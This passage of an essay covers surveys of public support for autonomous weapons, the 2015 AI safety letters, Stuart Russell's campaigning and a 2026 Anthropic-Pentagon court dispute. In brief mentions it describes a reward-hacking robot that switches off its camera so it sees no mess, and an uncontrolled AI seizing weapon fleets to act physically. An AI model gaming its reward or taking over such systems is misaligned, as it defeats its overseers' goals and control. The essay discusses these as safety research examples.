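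The scenario involved terrorists, which might have made people more willing to accept any weapon. The team, now with Anja Dahlmann, therefore ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, some participants read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state. The type of enemy made no significant difference. Information about the risk of mistakes had a similar effect in all four countries, and Chinese participants were more supportive overall than the others.

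### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey on military uses of AI, conducted online with 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, starting in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate it would be for armed forces to use AI in six ways, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The six uses were studying satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, steering drones that disrupt enemy communications, identifying targets for later air strikes, suggesting attacks during a battle, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

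People in every country rated the last use lowest. The table compares it with the use of satellite images. The final column shows average agreement, also out of 7, with a statement that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence.

| Country | AI studies satellite images | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 5.60 |
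| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 5.54 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 5.59 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 5.65 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 4.85 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 5.40 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.33 |

A rating of 4 is the middle of the scale, so only British respondents were, on average, against the fully autonomous system. Yet respondents in every country also agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with averages between 5.49 in China and 6.17 in Germany. These answers are hard to reconcile. The wording may be part of the explanation, since the question described a "defence system" that destroys "units", which sounds more like shooting down missiles than hunting people. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

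The ratings may also make the public look more favourable than it is. Many people, including more than a quarter of the French sample, rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge. People with strong moral objections to autonomous killing were more likely to give no ratings, so the averages leave out some of the weapons' opponents. The high number of people without an opinion also supports Horowitz's view that many answers in this field are not settled convictions.

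Jungherr and colleagues then examined which other opinions predicted average support for military AI across all six uses. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Among otherwise similar respondents, each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support. Readiness to use military force came second, at 0.17. Moral opposition to autonomous killing made almost no difference to average support, though it clearly lowered support for the one system that would kill by itself.

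A campaign about killer robots may therefore persuade people to reject autonomous weapons without changing their minds about software that recommends targets. That would be a serious gap for anyone worried about an officer approving each of the software's suggestions in a few seconds. Jungherr and colleagues think campaigners would have to connect the two issues explicitly.

Among people with similar views of AI's benefits, those who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the autonomous system. The researchers had predicted the opposite. France, Britain, the United States and Finland, the four countries most worried about unchecked AI, all gave the autonomous system fairly low ratings, but this correlation between countries doesn't show that fear of AI turns individuals against the weapon. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous also want their own army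 to have it before an enemy does, or perhaps they simply regard it as powerful in every respect. A survey carried out at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For the same reason, it can't show that a good opinion of AI causes support for its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with smart toasters might matter more than fears of killer robots. But they measured beliefs about AI's benefits, not experience with toasters or any other product.

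### Fear of AI in general

Most experiments on robot films and the name "killer robots" concern weapons. There is less evidence on whether such stories have made people afraid of AI in general, and much of it is correlational. Television researchers have found that heavy viewers tend to have more reservations about science and technology, but also more faith in what science can achieve. The effect may depend on the kind of programme, and viewers choose what they watch, so it is difficult to say how fiction affects them.

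Many people accept that AI could be catastrophic. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten the future of humanity. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, average agreement that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence was above the midpoint of the scale in all nine countries. That statement is easy to agree with because it is limited to what AI "could" do if nobody checks it.

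The wording can even make a distant danger look more worrying than a near one. Americans in that survey agreed more with the statement about humanity's existence (5.59) than with the statement that AI was likely to cause widespread unemployment (5.23). This does not mean that they worry more about extinction than about their jobs, because it takes more confidence to say that something is likely than to say that it could happen.

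Critics of the more dramatic warnings fear instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Oren Etzioni made a similar complaint about Elon Musk in 2017. If the critics are right, people who hear warnings about extinction should become less worried about existing harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and set their analysis plan in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried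 the participants were about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. Because the researchers decided who read which headlines, both findings are evidence about the headlines' effects. The nine-country survey is consistent with these findings, although it shows only a correlation. People who worried about AI as a threat to humanity also tended to worry about unemployment, the manipulation of voters and losing control over their lives.

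The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one danger at a time. They are weaker evidence against the claim that years of news coverage could change what the public thinks about, since participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. Survey participants can also report a great deal of worry about every risk on the list, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. One danger could therefore still crowd out another in news coverage and parliamentary debate, even if readers and voters continued to care about both.

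## What the debate did to the priorities of AI safety researchers

Very few people worked full-time on AI safety in 2015, so research time was limited. Their documents usually treat autonomous weapons separately from the danger of losing control of advanced AI. It is much harder to show that they did this to avoid being associated with the Terminator.

### Two letters from the same institute

In early January 2015 about 70 researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. The Future of Life Institute organised the meeting and invited no reporters so that people would speak candidly, according to Popular Science. On 11 January the institute published an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that the first signatories included the three founders of Google DeepMind, Nick Bostrom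 and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not propose a law, a ban or a pause. Only the longer research document attached to the letter mentions weapons. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) also published that document as an article under the letter's title.

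The institute's July letter was about nothing but weapons, and its signatories did not mention machines turning against their makers.

| | January 2015 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatories wanted | More research on robust and beneficial AI | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and their funders | Governments |
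| The danger | AI systems that do not do what people want | Cheap weapons that do what their owners want |
| Signatures eventually collected | At least 11,251 | At least 34,378 |

Many people signed both the January letter and the July letter. Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), the press release for the July letter, names 19 AI and robotics researchers. At least 11 of them had also signed the January letter, including Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh, Geoffrey Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports that two of the centre's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, signed in July. Some people whose main concern was human extinction were therefore willing to campaign against killer robots.

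Signing did not commit anyone to much. Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015) that a person could consistently call for a ban and still work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an unprovoked attack with such weapons. Signing the January letter also did not prove that someone feared superintelligence. Oren Etzioni signed both letters, but in 2017 he accused Elon Musk of distracting people with that fear.

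### How the press mixed them up

The letters came from the same institute within seven months, and reporters led with the same signatories, Musk and Stephen Hawking. The technology site eTeknix confused the two. It gave the title of the January letter and quoted a long passage from it, but said that more than 1,000 experts were "imploring the military" to give AI a lower priority.

More often, journalists reported the July letter as a warning about a robot uprising. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles in about 40 languages. LiveScience's headline began "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and BuzzFeed's was "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want To Save Us From The Terminators". The campaign's list is also imprecise, since it includes several articles about Hawking's online question session on AI, some published days before the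 letter.

Some people also mistook arguments about superintelligence for arguments about killer robots. Slate Star Codex's 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes an article that presented Andrew Ng's doubts about superintelligence as "the case against killer robots".

Researchers themselves did not always keep the two subjects apart. The day after he presented the July letter in Buenos Aires, Russell was due to give a talk there called "Killer robots, the end of humanity, and all that", and a reporter could reasonably have concluded from the title that the subjects were the same.

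### Stuart Russell's two causes

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell describes how he became involved in the debate. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a campaign against killer robots, which might shoot children playing with toy guns. The email puzzled him because he belonged to one of the organisation's local committees and knew it for investigating atrocities committed by people.

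After his "initial confusion", Russell suggested starting with a code of conduct for computer scientists, which might include a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." He thought any normal person would agree with this, but soon found that good arguments had little influence in arms control.

In 2015 the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva invited Stuart Russell to speak as an AI expert. He explained autonomy by comparing a weapon to a chess program, whose programmers write the code but do not choose the moves. He doubted that moral appeals would persuade governments that distrusted each other, so he appealed to their self-interest. He described armed quadcopters smaller than a tin of shoe polish. Each could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and a million might fit in a shipping container.

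The Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors liked the talk very much, but the American and British delegates did not. Russell suspected that these two governments wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons. He hoped they would eventually remember the history of biological weapons. In 1966 American scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that such weapons would become cheap and widespread, and in 1969 Richard Nixon renounced them because he had decided they would make the United States less secure.

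After Geneva, Russell and his allies decided they needed more than slide presentations. They launched the July letter, and Russell followed it in 2017 with the film *Slaughterbots*. He reports that stills from it began to replace pictures of Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. The Russian ambassador asked angrily why they were discussing science fiction that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

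In late 2019 Russell joined a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban at the home of Max Tegmark, the institute's president. They considered a compromise that would set a minimum size for autonomous weapons, ruling out swarms of tiny drones but letting the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought the compromise would be better than nothing but would in practice concede that machines may decide whom to kill.

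Throughout these years, Russell also worked on how to control machines more intelligent than people. When Carnegie Council (2020) asked whether autonomous weapons were his biggest worry about AI, he said he would like to keep them "as a separate concern" as far as possible. The weapons worried him because "we would make billions of them", not because they would be too smart. His main concern was that companies and governments were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology that nobody knew how to control.

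Russell separated the two problems because they have different causes, and he kept campaigning about both. He is an advocate looking back, so his account may make his choices seem more orderly than they were. It still shows that a researcher can treat weapons as a separate subject without neglecting them.

### Mistaken goals instead of malice

Russell's slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, listed "armies of robots" and "spontaneous malevolence" among the common misconceptions about advanced AI. A system could affect humanity through an internet connection, without robots or hatred. It would only have to be very good at achieving something that people did not really want, like the magic that turned everything King Midas touched to gold, including his food.

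The slides also contain a version of the too-late argument. Russell urged researchers to start early on the problem of control because "commercial and military momentum will only increase". Steve Goose had expressed much the same fear of entrenchment about weapons in 2013.

Russell and colleagues give a more everyday example of a mistaken goal. If engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, it may repeatedly dump the dirt it has collected onto the floor and clean it up again. The robot is following its instructions, but the engineers should have made a clean floor the goal.

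Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this kind of example into a research agenda. They defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from the poor design of an AI system. They then described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to its destination.
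- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones, although people can check its decisions only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

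The paper paired each problem with experiments that researchers could begin immediately. It describes a machine whose designers have made ordinary mistakes, with no army or villain involved.

Most of the five problems could just as easily affect an autonomous weapon. A drone trained to recognise tanks in a desert might make new errors in a town, an example of distributional shift. Noel Sharkey's worry about the child with the ice cream also described an accident in this sense, so the technical work is relevant to weapons even where researchers did not mention them.

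### Where the agendas put weapons

The document attached to the January letter has more about weapons than any other agenda from this period. Russell and colleagues list autonomous weapons among short-term questions of law and ethics, alongside self-driving cars and privacy. They ask whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban it, and whether states could enforce a ban. They cite *Losing Humanity* as evidence that some organisations wanted a ban.

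The document discusses weapons again in its computer science section, because people may want to keep "meaningful human control" of them after they start operating. Its long-term section, on much more capable systems, uses the same phrase for the problem of correcting a machine that has reasons to avoid correction. The campaigners' standard for weapons had thus become a name for a central problem of AI safety.

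Amodei and colleagues give weapons far less space. They cite the July letter in their introduction as the reference for concerns about AI's military implications, and again near the end in a list entry called "Abuse", about preventing people from using AI to attack or harm others. They call research on such topics urgent and promising, but outside the subject of their paper. This follows from their definition of an accident, which excludes cases where a weapon kills the people its owner intended to kill.

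Funders faced the same choice. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the field in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) separates the risk of losing control of advanced systems from risks to "peace, security, and privacy". It gives much more space to loss of control, but concludes that the second group of risks may be just as important.

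The reviewers worried less about autonomous weapons than about a danger raised by their adviser Dario Amodei, AI that could plan a country's whole military strategy. If one country expected another to acquire such a system, nuclear deterrence might become unstable. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. According to the review, such scenarios had not been a major focus for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

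Those two organisations each had a budget of only about $1 million a year, so they could not study everything. When the Future of Life Institute invited applications for the $10 million that Musk had given it, it included whether to ban some categories of autonomous weapons among its suggested research questions. It received about 300 applications, for a total of nearly $100 million.

### Did researchers want to avoid the Terminator?

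Some researchers disliked the killer-robot image, and it affected how they presented their work. Bart Selman told Popular Science that one purpose of the January letter was to calm the hysteria spread by journalists while drawing attention to nearer-term problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said its organisers wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without "a picture of a gun-toting robot".

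This is direct evidence about the letter's tone and the reasons for writing it, but it does not show that anyone gave weapons a lower priority because of the films. None of the three said so, and the agendas of 2015 and 2016 contain no such statement.

Amodei and colleagues come closest to distancing themselves from killer robots. They avoided "extreme scenarios" because, they argued, these can lead to speculative discussions that lack precision. But their example was Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, rather than an armed robot, so they were distancing themselves more from other safety researchers than from Hollywood. They may also have wanted to look respectable to colleagues, but that is a guess.

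Concern about the field's image also pushed some researchers towards the subject of weapons. Thousands of researchers signed the July letter, and they wanted a ban partly to prevent a public backlash against AI.

A better-documented explanation for the separation is that the two groups had different demands. The campaigners wanted a treaty, while most AI safety advocates in 2015 wanted research, and some were anxious not to be mistaken for people who wanted bans. Slate Star Codex insisted that the movement's leaders agreed with sceptics that it would be foolish to demand a ban on AI research. GiveWell's reviewers thought it was too early to call for regulation of advanced AI, because nobody understood the risks or the options well enough. They were in effect doubting P3 of the too-late argument, the premise that people know enough to write a well-aimed rule.

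We also can't infer much about what researchers will work on from their dislike of the Terminator films. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed the January letter, criticised the films in BBC News' *Why Terminator* when a new one came out in 2019. He said they did not fit researchers' understanding of how AI systems work, and that people were "very far from super-intelligent AI systems". He later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which covers loss of control at length.

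### Do autonomous weapons belong in AI safety?

By 2020 the Future of Life Institute had the impression that many people concerned about catastrophic risks were sceptical about its work on weapons. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, tried to persuade them. A forum discussion of his case, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, is named after one of his arguments. To govern very powerful AI, rival states would have to avoid an arms race, agree on which decisions machines may make, and find ways to check each other's software. Autonomous weapons already raise these problems, so governments could practise solving them while mistakes do less harm.

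A critic in that discussion drew the opposite lesson, arguing that because advanced AI will almost certainly make life-and-death decisions one day, engineers should learn to design such systems well instead of avoiding them. The critic also thought opponents of the weapons had to show that designers would get the moral choices wrong, not merely that the choices were difficult.

As a test of whether states can agree to restrain AI, the talks on autonomous weapons have gone badly. After more than twelve years, states had agreed only to draft a text. That may be a useful warning about how consensus works between rivals, but governments may also have learned that they can block such rules with few consequences. The comparison is also imperfect because many countries can build armed drones, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models.

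Another reason to include weapons is that they might contribute to a much larger catastrophe. Russell wanted to keep the subjects apart, but he told Carnegie Council that taking over large fleets of autonomous weapons would give an AI system without a body a convenient way to act in the physical world. Limiting the fleets would then limit what an uncontrolled system could do, though it could still do great harm through computers alone, as Russell notes in his slides.

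*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* examines whether the weapons could cause a global catastrophe without such a takeover. It names four conditions: general AI progresses slowly compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences fall behind, and armies adopt swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. It concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. As of December 2026, the first condition looks particularly doubtful because general-purpose AI has advanced much faster than the swarms.

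A war can be terrible without causing human extinction. *Position*, a 2024 paper on AI-powered weapons, argues that these weapons deserve more attention from AI researchers because the danger they pose is nearer than that of superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions. It also warns that military use of AI makes wars easier to start and threatens the free exchange of ideas among researchers.

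Opponents say that working for a ban is arms control, which other people already do. After another open letter in 2017, Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good, should put no effort into a ban. Others thought the institute had assumed too readily that a new law would help. Some researchers who did worry about military AI thought its use with nuclear weapons was much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous drones were.

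Campaigning may also lose AI safety researchers the goodwill of governments whose help they need. For example, Russell's talk in Geneva was disliked by delegates from the United States and Britain, which are home to many of the leading AI developers. Officials who regard safety researchers as opponents of the armed forces may be less willing to hear their advice on testing AI models. But nobody has measured this effect, and Britain later set up a government institute that tests advanced AI, so its opposition to a weapons treaty did not stop it from taking AI safety seriously.

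The case for keeping the subjects separate is strongest for technical research. Someone studying why models hide their goals does not need an opinion about the Phalanx. The case is weaker for AI companies and governments, because the same general-purpose model can write software, analyse intelligence and perhaps help to choose targets. A company that sells such a model to an army has to decide which uses to allow, even if its researchers have never considered weapons part of their subject.

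### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei faced that decision as head of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier on security grounds.

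Anthropic challenged the decision, and the courts reached different results. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

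The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. AI safety researchers generally want developers to be able to correct and restrict a model after supplying it. An army has reason to fear the same power, since a supplier could use it to change or disable a system that soldiers depend on. These reasonable concerns will conflict whenever a private company supplies a model for military use.

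The July letter sought a ban that would bind every country, whereas Anthropic wanted only to limit how one customer used its product. Even if Anthropic had succeeded, the Pentagon could have looked for another supplier, so the limits would have restrained autonomous weapons only if competitors had insisted on them too.

The dispute supports the warning about goodwill, because a company known for its work on AI safety asked for a limit on autonomous weapons and ended up in court with its own government. Surveillance was also at issue, so weapons may not have been the only cause. The dispute also shows how difficult it has become to separate AI safety from weapons. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors could cite other researchers' work on weapons and leave the subject to them, but by 2026 he was running a company whose product the armed forces wanted to use without restrictions.
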